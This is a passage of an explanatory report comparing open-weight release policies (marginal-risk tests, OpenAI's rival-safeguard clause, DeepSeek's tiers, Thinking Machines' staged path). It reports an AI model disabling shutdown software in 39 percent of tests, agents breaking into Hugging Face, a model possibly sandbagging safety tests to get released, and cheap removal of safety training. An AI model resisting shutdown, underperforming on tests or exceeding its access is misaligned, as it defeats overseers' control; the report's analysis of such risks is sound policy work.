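The second is the range of people who get it. Tse and colleagues describe four groups: ordinary users who rely on published tricks, skilled developers with a single machine, professional teams, and organisations with resources like those of an AI company. Publishing a model gives it to all four at once. A professional team can then strip out the safeguards and post the result for ordinary users to download. The largest models are expensive to run and retrain, which gives some protection against amateurs, but a single stripped copy on a hosting service would weaken that protection.

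The third reason is that open models call for worst-case testing. Developers can fairly test a closed model as customers will use it, with its filters and refusals, but for an open model they have to estimate what a well-resourced person could get out of the weights after more training.

A developer could safely sell access to a model and still have good reason not to release its weights. This weakens an argument open developers sometimes make, that a model must be safe to release openly if a rival already sells access to an equally capable one.

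Tse and colleagues also allow for restrictions to loosen, because they weigh all of this against a society's resilience, or its ability to withstand and recover from harm. Better software security and compulsory checks on orders for synthetic DNA are two ways to build resilience. A model could be too dangerous to publish today but acceptable once most DNA suppliers screen their orders. Open models may also help build resilience by giving defenders tools. The limit on outcomes is therefore absolute, while the threshold for abilities changes with the state of the world.

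They recommend sorting models into three zones. In the green zone, the developer publishes the weights. In the yellow zone, it restricts access or releases the model in stages. If a model crosses a red line, meaning an unacceptable outcome in an area such as biological threats or cyberattacks, the developer suspends or postpones the release. Before choosing a zone, the developer has to consider versions of the model that have been stripped of safeguards or maliciously retrained, as well as the one it intends to publish. Developers should also look at risk across several releases, because small increases can add up to a large one.

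Tse and colleagues don't say how much lower the threshold should be, which is the weak point in their position. They ask for a holistic judgement across all these considerations rather than a separate test for each, and they make recommendations rather than promises. They also cite Z.ai's own GLM-5.3 as a good example, because Z.ai let vetted security partners evaluate it before opening access and published the weights last. Yet Fasano and colleagues reported that GLM-5.3 can build a complete, working cyberattack tool on its own. Perhaps defenders gain enough from the model to justify releasing it. But if a lower threshold allows that release, it isn't obvious what hacking capabilities it would rule out.

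### Whether a dangerous release is worth opposing

Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, argued in 2025 that it would often be a mistake for people worried about AI catastrophe to fight every release above such a threshold, though he did not play down the danger.

Greenblatt considered open-weight models that could significantly help amateurs make biological weapons. Anthropic had recently released Claude Opus 4 and could not rule out that it had reached this level. He guessed that publishing such models would cause about 100,000 more expected deaths a year than in a world where nobody published them and closed models had good safeguards. Nearly all of those deaths come from a small chance of a very large disaster. He put the deaths from COVID-19 at around 30 million and thought such models would raise the yearly chance of a comparable pandemic by somewhat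 more than 0.1 percentage points. An increase of exactly 0.1 points would give 30,000 expected deaths a year, so the rest of his estimate must come from the "somewhat more" and from the possibility of something worse than COVID-19. He stressed that the estimate was very uncertain and depended heavily on how many reasonably competent bioterrorists there are.

Valuing each life at $1 million to $10 million, he put the annual cost at $100 billion to $1 trillion. He doubted that publishing the weights, rather than offering the model as a service, would bring ordinary economic benefits that large, so on those terms alone a developer should not publish them.

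A larger risk changed Greenblatt's conclusion. He put the chance that AI systems eventually take over at roughly 30 percent. He thought open weights might lower it, because researchers outside the big companies can freely retrain open models and study their internal workings, and because the public gets a better idea of what AI can do. Even a small reduction in a risk that size could outweigh 100,000 deaths a year. He therefore advised people mainly worried about takeover not to campaign against these releases. He also said a campaign would use up a lot of political capital because open models are popular.

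He wouldn't campaign for them either. He described publishing such a model as "a large tax in blood" for an uncertain benefit, and as an aggressive act for a company to take on its own authority. He thought some things were well worth opposing:

- a company that breaks its published limit, or weakens it substantially without making an honest public case
- a company that misleads people about how dangerous its models are
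- a company that releases open weights at this level without serious testing, or without filtering virology out of the training data

Greenblatt also thought that publication would probably do more harm than good for more capable models, such as those that make AI research about one and a half times faster, survive and copy themselves without human help, or significantly speed up the development of new biological weapons. Even then, he was unsure that campaigning would be worth the effort, because he expected companies and governments to have lost their enthusiasm for open weights by that point.

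Greenblatt's argument depends on how much outside safety research needs the biggest open models, and this is its weakest part. One objection at the time was that safety researchers had barely used the full versions of DeepSeek's R1 and V3 and had worked mostly with much smaller models. If small models give most of the research benefit, a developer could publish those, keep the largest one closed, and avoid most of the deaths. Better tools may make large models more useful to researchers, though. Closed companies could give outside researchers deeper access to their models, and Greenblatt agreed that this would greatly weaken the case for open weights.

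Another objection is that a model might deliberately do badly in its safety tests so that its developer publishes it and it can then spread on its own. In that case, open weights would add to the risk that Greenblatt hopes they will reduce.

His distinction between a dangerous release and a broken promise is useful even to people who disagree with his numbers. Someone who thinks 100,000 expected deaths a year is far too many to accept and someone who thinks the estimate is absurd can both insist that a company keep its promises.

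### Vague thresholds and misplaced ones

Outsiders can judge whether a company has broken a promise only if they can tell what it promised. Terms like "significant uplift" and "substantially contribute" leave much of that to the company's interpretation. Meta admitted in 2025 that the science of testing could not yet supply definite numbers for uplift, and it left the final assessment to senior decision-makers. If a model cut the time a graduate student needs to fix a failed experiment from six weeks to four, a company eager to publish the model could call that a convenience, while a more cautious company could call it a material factor.

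Greenblatt pointed to a case of this kind. By mid-2025, OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had released o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 without special biological safeguards, although the models outscored expert virologists on a test of practical virology questions. He thought it quite plausible that these models had crossed the companies' thresholds, with perhaps a 35 percent chance for o3 if someone drew out its full abilities, and he knew of no public test that could rule this out. When a threshold leaves that much room for doubt, a company can sincerely believe for a long time that it has not reached it.

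There is a decent reason for some of the vagueness. Meta did not publish the full steps of its scenarios, or all the abilities each would require, because it was still working out how to balance transparency and security. A precise public account of which step stops most would-be poisoners would help others get past it. Independent testers could avoid this problem by seeing the details and reporting only the result, which is a good argument for Amodei's mandatory tests, and for Zuckerberg's board if it gets experts and real authority.

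A fairly clear threshold can still be set too high. In 2025 Meta's hacking scenario required a model to break into a fully patched corporate network with strong login protection, from start to finish, without human help. Many hospitals and town councils do not run fully patched networks, so a model that could cripple them might have stayed below the threshold. In 2026 Meta lowered the threshold to cover networks with security typical of their kind.

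The new version also sets numerical thresholds. If a model solves fewer than 75 percent of simple hacking challenges in every category, with ten attempts at each, Meta rates it moderate or lower. Otherwise, Meta provisionally rates it high and delays deployment until it has run harder tests. A model could receive a final high rating by, for example, producing working attack code for a critical flaw in popular software. Outsiders can dispute these figures and may soon need to, because a limit like that could catch nearly every leading model if hacking ability keeps growing as Alexander expects.

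A misplaced threshold is a less serious problem than a vague one, because critics can point out the error and the company can correct it, preferably before the company has a model that the change would help it release. If the threshold is vague, nobody outside the company can tell whether it is in the wrong place or whether the company has already passed it.

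## Judging a release by the risk it adds

A developer that can't say exactly where a model becomes too dangerous can instead ask how much more danger people would face if it published the model than if it withheld it. That difference is the release's marginal risk, the risk it adds beyond that of closed models, existing open models and older technology. Parts of Meta's rules already depended on this kind of comparison, and a marginal-risk limit bases the whole decision on it.

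In February 2024, Kapoor, Bommasani and 23 co-authors set out a six-step method for making the comparison in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*. They adapted it from a method that computer security engineers use to plan defences. Most of them were academics, but some were from Meta, Hugging Face, GitHub and Mozilla, which have an interest in open release.

### The six steps, applied to finding software flaws

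The authors tried the steps on software that finds security flaws automatically, which attackers can use to break into systems.

1. Name the threat, including who would carry it out and how. Here the attackers could be lone hackers, small groups or teams working for a government, and they would use a model to search programs for holes.
2. Work out the risk that exists without open models. Attackers already have an advantage, because they need one hole and defenders have to close all of them. They also have good tools. Hackers have long used "fuzzing", which means feeding a program odd inputs until it breaks, and anyone can download the Metasploit attack toolkit for free.
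3. Describe the defences that exist without open models. Companies protect their systems in layers, so that a hole in one layer doesn't expose the rest. They run the same flaw-finding tools on their own software, and many pay outsiders who report bugs.
4. Look for evidence that open models add to the risk. The authors knew of no case in which a criminal had successfully used one to find flaws automatically. Sellers on the dark web advertised such tools, but nobody could tell whether they ran on open models. Closed models did not look much safer either. The authors showed ChatGPT and the open Llama-2 the same piece of flawed code, and both spotted the problem. A closed provider can watch for such requests, but it can't easily tell a burglar from a programmer checking their own work.
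5. Ask how easily defenders could adapt. They can use the same models. Google had already added one to VirusTotal, its malware detection service, to explain what suspicious files do.
6. State the assumptions. The conclusion holds only if defenders keep better access to the best flaw-finding tools, invest in using them, and don't lose ground as models improve.

The authors concluded that open models added little risk of this kind in early 2024. Because they wrote down their assumptions, a reader in late 2026 can see which ones to check again. Fasano and colleagues' findings about GLM-5.3's hacking ability give reason to recheck the last one. The findings don't settle how much risk open models add, since an attacker might have got the same help from a closed model, but the 2024 conclusion is now too old to rely on.

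The same steps can also lead to a conclusion against open models. The paper applied them to fake sexual images of real people and found a considerable marginal risk. People had made such images with Photoshop for years, but anyone can fine-tune an open image model to depict a particular person, and non-experts can then use the result. Many of these models run on a phone. A closed developer can at least block such requests. There were also documented victims, so the harm was known to occur.

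### What earlier studies had left out

The authors then graded seven earlier studies, each on a different kind of misuse, by how fully they covered the six steps. Only a 2023 study of computer-generated child abuse imagery covered them all. It estimated how common the material was beforehand, examined existing legal and technical defences, and traced most of it to the open Stable Diffusion models.

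The gaps in the other six were mostly in the comparison. *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models*, which has shaped much of the argument for caution, discussed malware broadly, without identifying the attackers or how common such attacks already were. A study of disinformation showed that models make propaganda cheaper to write, but said little about the cost of spreading it, which is probably larger. A study of phishing did not examine how many of the emails existing filters would catch.

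The biological study matters most for release limits. In it, Gopal and colleagues asked whether publishing future models' weights would give untrained people access to pandemic viruses. Kapoor and colleagues found that the study described the threat clearly but did not compare what these people could learn from an open model with what they could learn from the internet, or from a closed model whose safeguards they had bypassed. It also did not explain how a lone attacker would manage without AI.

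These grades are easy to misuse. According to the paper, an incomplete study isn't necessarily flawed, but it doesn't show on its own that open models increased the risk. That doesn't mean they didn't increase it. A company that wants to publish a model could quote "no evidence of marginal risk" when nobody has done the comparison.

### The US government's version

The National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), part of the US Commerce Department, used the idea in a July 2024 report on open weights, which President Biden had requested in his 2023 executive order on AI. The word "marginal" appears in the first sentence of the report's *Public Safety* chapter, which covers weapons and hacking.

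NTIA found that no model then available, open or closed, gave people more help with weapons than information already on the internet. It expected this might change with models that reason better over many steps, or that developers train on confidential data. It also warned against looking only at information, since a would-be attacker still needs equipment and skill to make the pathogen or chemical.

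NTIA was less sure how an open model compared with a closed one. It wanted researchers to measure the difference between tricking a future closed model into helping and modifying an open one, separately for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. It cited a team that had removed the safety training from a version of Llama 2 for less than $200 without harming the model's performance.

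Another reason for worst-case testing is that others may fine-tune an open model on data its developer chose to leave out. NTIA cited a comment from the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security about Evo, an open model trained on DNA. Less than a month after its release, somebody had fine-tuned it on data about the protein shells of a family of viruses that infect humans.

NTIA again called the marginal risk unclear for hacking, and thought it would vary with the type of attack and the attacker's skill. It expected the largest near-term effect in phishing and other ways of deceiving people. It suggested that experienced hackers might not bother to rebuild their methods around a new tool.

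NTIA recommended that the government monitor open models and collect evidence, but not restrict them for the time being. That was reasonable in 2024, when the added risk was unclear and the models were weak, but it put the burden of proof on anyone who wanted a limit. President Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025, and his administration's AI Action Plan that July called for encouraging open-weight models. Neither step set a level of added risk at which a developer should stop. The ban on Chinese open models that some in Washington considered in 2026 would have sorted models by country of origin, not by added risk.

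### Why the rule is attractive

A marginal-risk rule fits the decision a developer faces, which is whether to release one more model into a world where virology textbooks and Metasploit are already available. If people could find the same information with a search engine, withholding the model would hurt students and researchers and protect almost nobody. Kapoor and colleagues cited two studies from early 2024 which found that language models did not significantly improve access to the information needed for a biological attack, compared with the internet alone. The same models might have looked alarming if judged only by what they could recite.

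The rule also requires people to show their evidence. By working through the six steps, two experts who disagree about an open model may find that one has been thinking about amateurs and the other about governments, or that they agree about the attack but disagree about the defences. The comparison also applies to closed models, so nobody can assume that a model is safe because it is available only through a company's service.

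Demanding evidence becomes a problem when the evidence can arrive only after release. The software example relied on a search for criminals who had already used open models successfully. Such a search is useful for judging models that are already public, but a developer deciding whether to release a new model has no record of misuse to examine, and can get one only by releasing it. The developer has to rely on tests, and treat a missing test result as a reason to run the test.

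The authors did not present the framework as a complete way to decide on releases. It doesn't weigh benefits against risks or count what people lose when a developer withholds a model, and it covers only known dangers. They also warned that it wouldn't by itself get developers and other companies to coordinate, and the main objection follows from that limitation.

### How four careful releases cross a line

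The objection is that every release becomes part of what already exists, so the next developer compares its model with a more dangerous world.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that testers score models on a hazard scale and most experts think a model above 75 should not be public. The best open model scores 40. Every developer follows the rule that a release may score at most 10 points above the best open model already available. Four developers then publish in turn.

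| Developer | Best open model before | New model | Points added |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40 | 49 | 9 |
| B | 49 | 58 | 9 |
| C | 58 | 67 | 9 |
| D | 67 | 76 | 9 |

Nobody has broken the rule, yet anyone can now download a model that is past the line. If A had gone from 40 to 76 in one release, the rule would have blocked that release for adding 36 points. One company could get the same result alone by publishing an intermediate model every few months, which is why Tse and colleagues asked developers to look at risk across several releases.

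A smaller allowance only slows this down. With a limit of 3 points per release, the twelfth release would still pass 75. That might take years if one company publishes once a year, but much less if a dozen do.

D is truthful when it says its model adds only 9 points. It can also say that withholding the model would make little difference to an attacker who already has C's. Whether that is right depends on how much those 9 points would help the attacker.

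Defenders of the rule can reply that it should measure harm, not points. If people who fail with a model scoring 67 succeed with one scoring 76, then D's release adds far more harm than A's did, and a proper comparison would show this. They are right, and the rule works wherever danger rises in a sudden jump that testers can see. Their reply doesn't help if danger rises smoothly, or if the tests are too crude to show the jump, which is likely while developers can't put definite numbers on uplift.

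The objection also applies less to the original framework than to the way a developer would naturally use it. Kapoor and colleagues asked about the risks and defences that exist *without* open models. Read strictly, this means B, C and D compare their models with a world without open models, so A's release doesn't raise their baseline. They also allowed for other baselines, including hypothetical ones. The problem arises when a developer judging a single release counts its rivals' open models as part of the existing risk. Under its new policy, for example, DeepSeek compares a model with a reference set of existing ones. Even the strict reading leaves closed models in the baseline, though, and those improve too. If people can get around a closed model's safeguards, its release makes the next open model look less dangerous by comparison.

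### Holding the baseline still

Developers could repair the rule by counting the total risk added since some starting point, by continuing to compare new models with the world as it was on a fixed date, or by adding an absolute limit on top of the marginal one. The table applies each repair to the same four models.

| New model | Moving baseline, at most 10 points each | Total since 40, at most 30 points | Baseline frozen at 40, at most 10 points | Absolute limit of 75 |
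|---|---|---|---|---|
| 49 | Publish | Publish | Publish | Publish |
| 58 | Publish | Publish | Withhold | Publish |
| 67 | Publish | Publish | Withhold | Publish |
| 76 | Publish | Withhold | Withhold | Withhold |

On a single scale, each of the three repairs amounts to a fixed threshold, at 70, 50 and 75 respectively. They differ in who has to cooperate and in what happens over time.

A running total has to cover the whole industry. If each developer counts only its own releases, each has added 9 points and nobody reaches 30. Someone therefore has to keep the shared tally, using one scale that every company accepts. A shared total also creates a fairness problem, because A, B and C use up 27 points and leave D with 3, however careful D has been. Companies would have a reason to publish early to claim their share. The advantage of a tally is that it can include risks that a single score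 leaves out. A new model that scores 49 but runs on a laptop adds no points if a 49 is already public, yet it gives that ability to many more people than one that needs a rack of servers.

A frozen baseline needs no such cooperation, and a closed developer already uses one. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company's policy for its most dangerous models, a model reaches the "High" biological threshold if it gives novices meaningful help beyond what they could get from unlimited access to the tools of 2021. A rival's recent release can't make OpenAI's next model look harmless on that measure. Meta's 2026 comparison with a world without general-purpose AI works similarly, but it defines the baseline by excluding a kind of tool instead of by choosing a date.

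Testing a model against a fixed 2021 baseline will get harder every year, because testers can't give a control group the internet of 2021 and have to estimate how that group would have done. The comparison also becomes less relevant to the developer's decision. By 2030, a model might be far past the 2021 baseline and still be weaker than a dozen models that anyone can download, so withholding it would protect very few people. A developer can deal with this by moving the baseline date forward, but if it does so whenever the date becomes inconvenient, it is back to a moving baseline, only one that is updated less often.

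An absolute limit is the simplest repair. Developers keep the marginal rule for everything below 75 and publish nothing above that. The limit stops a slow climb past 75, while the marginal rule blocks sudden leaps. Somebody still has to choose the limit, which could be vague or set in the wrong place. And if one company ignores it and publishes a model at 76, the others face the original question again.

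After one company releases a model past the line, other developers still have good reason to keep the limit, at least until someone has measured how much risk a second release would add. A developer can commit to this on its own. Someone who judges releases by marginal risk would say that withholding is pointless by then because the harm is done, but the second model may be cheaper to run or easier to modify than the first. If the limit ended as soon as one company broke it, every company would also have a reason to wait for another to go first.

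### When a rival drops its safeguards

Closed developers apply the same reasoning to safeguards. OpenAI's framework requires strong protection against misuse before the company offers outside customers a model with "High" ability in biology or hacking. But OpenAI may lower its requirements in that area if another leading developer releases an equally dangerous model without comparable safeguards.

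OpenAI set conditions for lowering its requirements in response to a rival's release. It must first rigorously confirm that the release has happened. It must also judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, acknowledge the change publicly, and keep its safeguards "more protective than the other AI developer", with evidence to support that claim. OpenAI presented the clause as a response to shifts among the leading developers. Fortune (2025) reported that the clause drew criticism when the updated framework came out.

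The clause has a sensible purpose. If criminals can get the same help elsewhere without restrictions, strict filters at OpenAI stop fewer attacks while still blocking legitimate users, as Hugging Face found when hosted models refused to read its attack logs. Safeguards also cost money, so a rival that skips them can charge less. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that OpenAI's new monitoring of its most capable models adds about 20 percent to the computing they need.

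The condition about overall risk is a marginal-risk test, though, and it has the same weakness as the test in the hazard scale example. Suppose three closed developers have clauses like OpenAI's and a fourth releases a dangerous model with no safeguards. Each of the three can correctly conclude that relaxing its own rules adds little to the risk the fourth has created. If they all relax, the public faces four poorly protected models instead of one. The requirement to keep stronger safeguards than the careless rival prevents the worst outcome, but the least careful company still determines how far the others may lower theirs.

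Once a model's weights are published, the requirement to have more protective safeguards than its developer is almost meaningless, because practically any filter on a hosted service is more protective than safeguards that users can strip out. An open-weight release could therefore loosen the rules at a closed company that would never publish weights itself, and the only remaining check would be the judgement about overall risk. OpenAI makes that judgement about its own product. Its internal safety group advises, but the company's leaders make the final decision and can do so without the group.

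The framework can also lead to a similar result less visibly. When the safety group decides whether a model's safeguards are good enough, it considers, among other things, the baseline risk from other companies' dangerous models. This is part of the ordinary review, so the promise to announce an adjustment doesn't clearly apply. OpenAI does promise to publish information about the safeguards on any model past the "High" threshold, but it may redact or summarise this information. An outsider might see weaker safeguards without learning that a rival's release was part of the reason.

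OpenAI's policy therefore uses a fixed baseline to decide whether a model is dangerous and a moving one to decide how strong its safeguards should be. The fixed baseline is better because a rival's behaviour can't change the finding that a model gives novices serious help with a biological weapon, so if OpenAI later weakens its safeguards, it has to do so for a model it has already called dangerous.

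This may change. In May 2026 OpenAI (2026) called the framework the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks, but in August it announced a rewrite. On 1 September, when OpenAI's *Path to Astra* rated Astra "Critical" for hacking, the company still linked to its April 2025 announcement of the framework. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), from 18 November, describes safety reviews at each stage of development and the decision to hold back GPT-6.1 Astra. OpenAI does not appear to have published the rewritten framework by early December, so the April 2025 clause seems to be the latest public wording. According to Constantin, the rewrite followed Astra's hacking ability and the break-in at Hugging Face. Both were problems with OpenAI's own models, so the company may see no need to change a clause about its rivals.

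## Release in tiers: DeepSeek's policy and Thinking Machines' staged path

DeepSeek also combines a moving baseline with a fixed one. On 3 December 2026 it published a document whose title translates as "DeepSeek AI Systemic Risk Management Policy Summary". Under this policy, DeepSeek decides how much scrutiny a new model needs by comparing it with other available models. For more capable models, it then assesses how close the remaining risk comes to a red line, an outcome it is not willing to risk.

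DeepSeek restated its commitment to publishing weights in the twelve-page document, according to 程 (2026), *刚刚，DeepSeek改写规则！不是所有模型都能开源*, a report for the technology outlet Zhidongxi. Its reasons resemble those in the July letter from Microsoft, Nvidia and others, and include local control of data for organisations that run a model themselves. 赵 (2026), *DeepSeek为开源划分“门槛”*, a report for the Beijing News, adds that DeepSeek wants to keep the value of publishing weights while managing the risks, and does not regard openness itself as a risk.

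### Four dangers and three questions

DeepSeek examines its models for four kinds of danger: cyberattacks, chemical and biological risks, harmful manipulation, and loss of control. Harmful manipulation means the large-scale use of persuasion or deception to change what people believe or do. Loss of control means people can no longer reliably steer, modify or shut down a model. According to 赵, the behaviours DeepSeek puts in this category include a model deceiving people, copying itself, resisting changes to its goals, seeking power, and building or improving AI systems on its own.

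Meta's 2025 scenarios were about people using a model to attack others, which a developer can make harder by withholding the weights. Withholding weights does less to prevent loss of control, because a developer can also lose control of a model running on its own machines. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face although nobody had published their weights.

In each of the four areas, DeepSeek asks before a release what the model can do, whether it tends to do it, and whether the safeguards available for this kind of release can reduce the risk to an acceptable level. In *DeepSeek发布AI风险管理政策，最强模型开源将面临更严审核*, a report for the financial news service Yicai, 刘 (2026) illustrates the second question by distinguishing a model that can deceive people but has no tendency to do so from one that has both the ability and the tendency.

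A model's tendencies can change greatly with its instructions, as the Beijing safety group Fangcun AI found when it tested DeepSeek V4.1 Flash in October. When testers warned the model that a shutdown was imminent, it disabled the shutdown software in 39 percent of tests, according to The Straits Times' *DeepSeek AI model shows safety gaps in independent tests*. When they explicitly told it to allow the shutdown, the figure fell to 2 percent. DeepSeek could add such an instruction to every conversation on its own service. But anyone who downloads a model writes their own instructions and can retrain it, so a good answer to the second question matters less when DeepSeek is deciding whether to publish weights.

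### One model, two decisions

DeepSeek therefore assesses the public weights separately from the hosted service (its website and API). The same model might pass for the service, where filters can block a dangerous answer, but fail for publication.

For models DeepSeek may publish, its test without service-level safeguards shows how they would behave for an ordinary user on the day of download. This test is easier to pass than worst-case testing because the model still has the refusals it learned in training. If DeepSeek added a fine-tuning study, it could meet the stricter standard set by Tse and colleagues.

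程 describes three layers of protection. During training, DeepSeek checks where its data comes from, filters it, and then teaches the model safer behaviour with labelled examples. It adds filters to the hosted service. For published weights, it provides a model card (a document describing the model and its limits), uses its licence and terms of use to prohibit the harms it has identified, and monitors public reports and research for problems after release.

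Of these measures, only the data filtering would do much to hinder someone determined to misuse a downloaded copy. DeepSeek seems to recognise this, because for its middle tier it prioritises measures that keep working after publication.

### The three tiers

DeepSeek places each model in one of three tiers, L1, L2 or L3, separately for each risk area. Its two reference sets are the strongest models that anyone can download and the world's leading models available only through a controlled service.

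| Tier | How the model compares in a risk area | What DeepSeek requires before it publishes the weights |
|---|---|---|
| L1 | Below the strongest open-weight model | The model passes the applicable safety assessment |
| L2 | At or above the strongest open-weight model, but below the frontier | Red-line analysis, strict mitigation, testing without service-level safeguards, consideration of a staged release, and approval by an internal ethics committee |
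| L3 | At or above the frontier | Red-line analysis that shows a sufficient safety margin, an internal record of that margin, and the committee's approval |

A safety margin is the distance DeepSeek judges to remain between a model's risk and a red line. If DeepSeek can't show a large enough margin at L3, it doesn't publish the weights.

Under this policy, DeepSeek releases an L1 model unless the assessment finds a problem, but it must show that an L3 model is safe enough before releasing it. L3 is a real release limit because DeepSeek has stated in advance when it will not publish. L2 is less definite. DeepSeek must carry out the red-line analysis at L2, but it explicitly requires a safety margin only at L3. IT之家, a Chinese technology news site, notes that DeepSeek also only has to *consider* a staged release at L2.

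Judging each area separately matters because a model's overall ranking can hide what it does best. Özcan and colleagues compare the May 2025 version of DeepSeek's R1 with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4. R1 scored higher on aggregate benchmarks, but Anthropic had flagged Opus 4 as potentially high risk for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The aggregate benchmarks were not designed to measure whether R1 was equally dangerous. Under DeepSeek's new rules, testers would have to compare the two models directly on biology and chemistry.

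A model can also be in different tiers for different risks. It might write attack code as well as the best hosted model but be less capable in chemistry than a model that is already public, which would make it L3 for cyberattacks and L1 for chemistry. Publishing the model would release both capabilities, so in practice the higher tier determines what DeepSeek does with the weights.

DeepSeek's flagship models may often be L2 or higher. If DeepSeek's last release was the strongest open-weight model in some area, any successor that is at least as good in that area reaches L2. A developer that copies the policy but publishes weaker models might never reach L2.

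### What moves and what stays fixed

The borders between the tiers depend on what other companies have released, so they move when those companies release something better. A rival's release doesn't shift the red lines, although DeepSeek draws on current research for its red-line analysis and may come to different conclusions as that research develops.

The combination works well as long as the public models are far from any red line, but less well once somebody has crossed one. Suppose again that an invented hazard scale has a red line at 75, and that the best open-weight model scores 40 and the best hosted model scores 60. A rival then publishes the weights of a model that scores 80.

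| Score of DeepSeek's new model | Tier before the rival's release | Tier after it |
|---|---|---|
| 39 | L1 | L1 |
| 50 | L2 | L1 |
| 65 | L3 | L1 |
| 78 | L3, and past the red line | L1, and still past the red line |

After the rival's release, all four models are in the tier with the lightest conditions, including the one DeepSeek would have had to withhold the day before, although none of them has become safer.

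DeepSeek does have ways to stop the model at 78. Even an L1 model must pass a safety assessment, and DeepSeek promises not to release any model whose remaining risk it judges unacceptable. It also records the risk a release adds and its cumulative contribution, which should help it notice a rising baseline. But the red-line analysis, the step best suited to catching this model, becomes compulsory only at L2. DeepSeek could fix this by running a short version of that analysis on every model it means to publish.

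Closed developers can also loosen DeepSeek's rules without publishing anything. L3 begins at the level of the best hosted models, so each advance by OpenAI or Anthropic raises the score at which DeepSeek has to show a safety margin. If the best hosted model in the example went from 60 to 70, DeepSeek's model at 65 would drop from L3 to L2. If the closed companies instead held back for a year, DeepSeek would reach L3 with a weaker model, and its strictest conditions would apply earlier.

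One practical argument for relative tiers is that a full analysis of every threat takes scarce experts a long time, and most new models are weaker than something already public. Comparing test scores is an easy way to decide where the experts should spend their time. The approach becomes weak when developers use the same comparison to decide which models can skip the analysis altogether.

### Who decides, and what they record

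An internal committee on the ethics of AI science and technology oversees and carries out the policy. Publishing any L2 or L3 model requires its approval. Yicai Global's *China's DeepSeek Releases AI Risk Management Policy* reports that the committee has at least seven members, including a chair and two vice-chairs, from the management, security, legal, policy, model, product and operations teams. It can invite outside experts when necessary.

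A committee like this is useful because someone outside the team that built the model has to agree to its release. The lawyers and security staff may also notice problems that the engineers miss. But every regular member works for DeepSeek, and some come from the product and operations teams, which have an interest in launching models. The independent board that Zuckerberg has promised to involve at Meta would be less exposed to such pressures.

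DeepSeek will not go ahead with a release if the remaining risk is unacceptable. 刘 takes this to mean that the company would postpone publishing the weights and adjust the model. Because DeepSeek assesses the two channels separately, it could presumably still offer the model on its website if the filters there reduced the risk enough.

For each harm, the staff combine test results with an account of how the harm would happen. They record how severe and how likely it would be, how uncertain they are, and the marginal and cumulative contributions. DeepSeek also promises to publish a model card with every general-purpose model. In it, DeepSeek will confirm that it evaluated the model under the policy, name the risk areas covered, summarise the results (including any from outside evaluators) and explain the release decision.

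DeepSeek records the safety margin internally, so outsiders may learn that it found enough room below a red line without learning how much. This limits how far they can verify the decision. 程 raises the related problem of how DeepSeek will quantify the margin. DeepSeek has at least begun to use outside evaluators. It commissioned Concordia AI, several of whose staff worked on the framework by Tse and colleagues, to assess DeepSeek-V4-Pro-0813 independently, and Concordia published its assessment on 25 November.

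### Thinking Machines' two questions

Thinking Machines Lab, an American company, approached the same decision differently a few months earlier. It had released two open-weight models, Inkling and Inkling-Small, and on 31 July it published *A Safe Path to Open Weights* (2026). In it, the company said developers should decide on such releases by asking whether the model is safe and whether the world around it is ready.

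The company favours openness because it thinks the people who do a job know best what AI should do in it, so they should be able to shape the models they use. It also worries that a few laboratories will end up with all the expertise. But it points to Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, which wrote working exploits without human guidance. It is unsure whether society would be safer if everyone had skills like that, and concludes that releasing weights indiscriminately is not safe.

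Thinking Machines judges the model by which harmful tasks it can complete, how accessible it is, and what happens when somebody removes its guardrails. The company also hopes to separate dangerous abilities from general intelligence, by choosing the training data carefully or changing the model after training, though it regards this as an open research question.

Thinking Machines looks for several layers of defence when it judges the conditions a model would be released into. Individual organisations need to fix their software early and catch attacks in progress, and researchers need to develop tools that let AI strengthen defences at scale. This is similar to what Tse and colleagues call a society's resilience, but Thinking Machines gives developers a larger role in building it. It plans to work with safety researchers and give them capable models so that defences improve before a wide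 release.

Defenders learn by using strong models, but each new group of users adds people who might misuse them. Thinking Machines' answer is to widen access gradually and, at each step, to choose "the most open option the evidence supports". It warns that the steps must follow one another quickly, or the lessons from one model will be out of date before anyone can use them.

This rule puts the burden of proof on those who want to open a model further, so access stays where it is if the evidence is inconclusive. In that respect Thinking Machines is stricter than DeepSeek is at L1, and closer to the standard Özcan and colleagues favour.

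Thinking Machines' staged path doesn't set a release limit, because the company doesn't name an ability or outcome at which it would refuse to publish, or define how much evidence is enough. Two careful people could apply the rule to the same model and reach opposite decisions. DeepSeek's L3 condition also leaves a lot to judgement, but an outsider can at least ask whether a model matched the frontier in hacking and, if it did, whether DeepSeek recorded a margin.

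### How the company assessed Inkling

Thinking Machines acknowledged that Inkling and Inkling-Small were not the most capable models available, so it mainly asked whether publishing them would add material risk beyond that of existing open-weight models. It tested them in three ways.

Its own staff tested what the models knew about weapons and hacking, and whether they could use that knowledge in realistic settings. They also tried direct requests for harmful content and tasks in which the models used tools. A separate test covered 17 languages and combined text, images and audio. It paired harmful requests with harmless ones that looked similar, because a model that refuses everything would score well on harmful requests alone. In all these tests, the models' results were in line with those of other open-weight models.

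Four outside organisations got early access to Inkling. Scale AI looked for general misuse that violated the company's rules for the model. Handshake AI tested how it treated vulnerable users, including on suicide, eating disorders and child safety. FAR.AI tried to draw out dangerous abilities in hacking and in chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Apollo Research looked for signs of loss of control, such as scheming, sabotage and awareness of being tested.

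Finally, the company ran a fine-tuning study to find the models' worst-case abilities. This goes further than DeepSeek's test without service-level safeguards. The fine-tuning study is probably the most informative of the three for open weights, because it comes closest to what a capable misuser would do.

From all this, Thinking Machines concluded that releasing Inkling was unlikely to add material risk. This finding concerns marginal risk, so it is reassuring only to the extent that the models used for comparison are themselves safe.

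The company recognised part of this problem. It wrote that showing a model doesn't advance the frontier of dangerous abilities is important but not sufficient, and it also asked whether Inkling made existing abilities easier to use. It considered the kinds of input the model handles, how far people can customise it, and how accessible it is. Two models with the same knowledge of chemistry might get the same score on a written test, but if only one could look at a photo of a failed experiment and point out the mistake, that one would be much more useful to a beginner.

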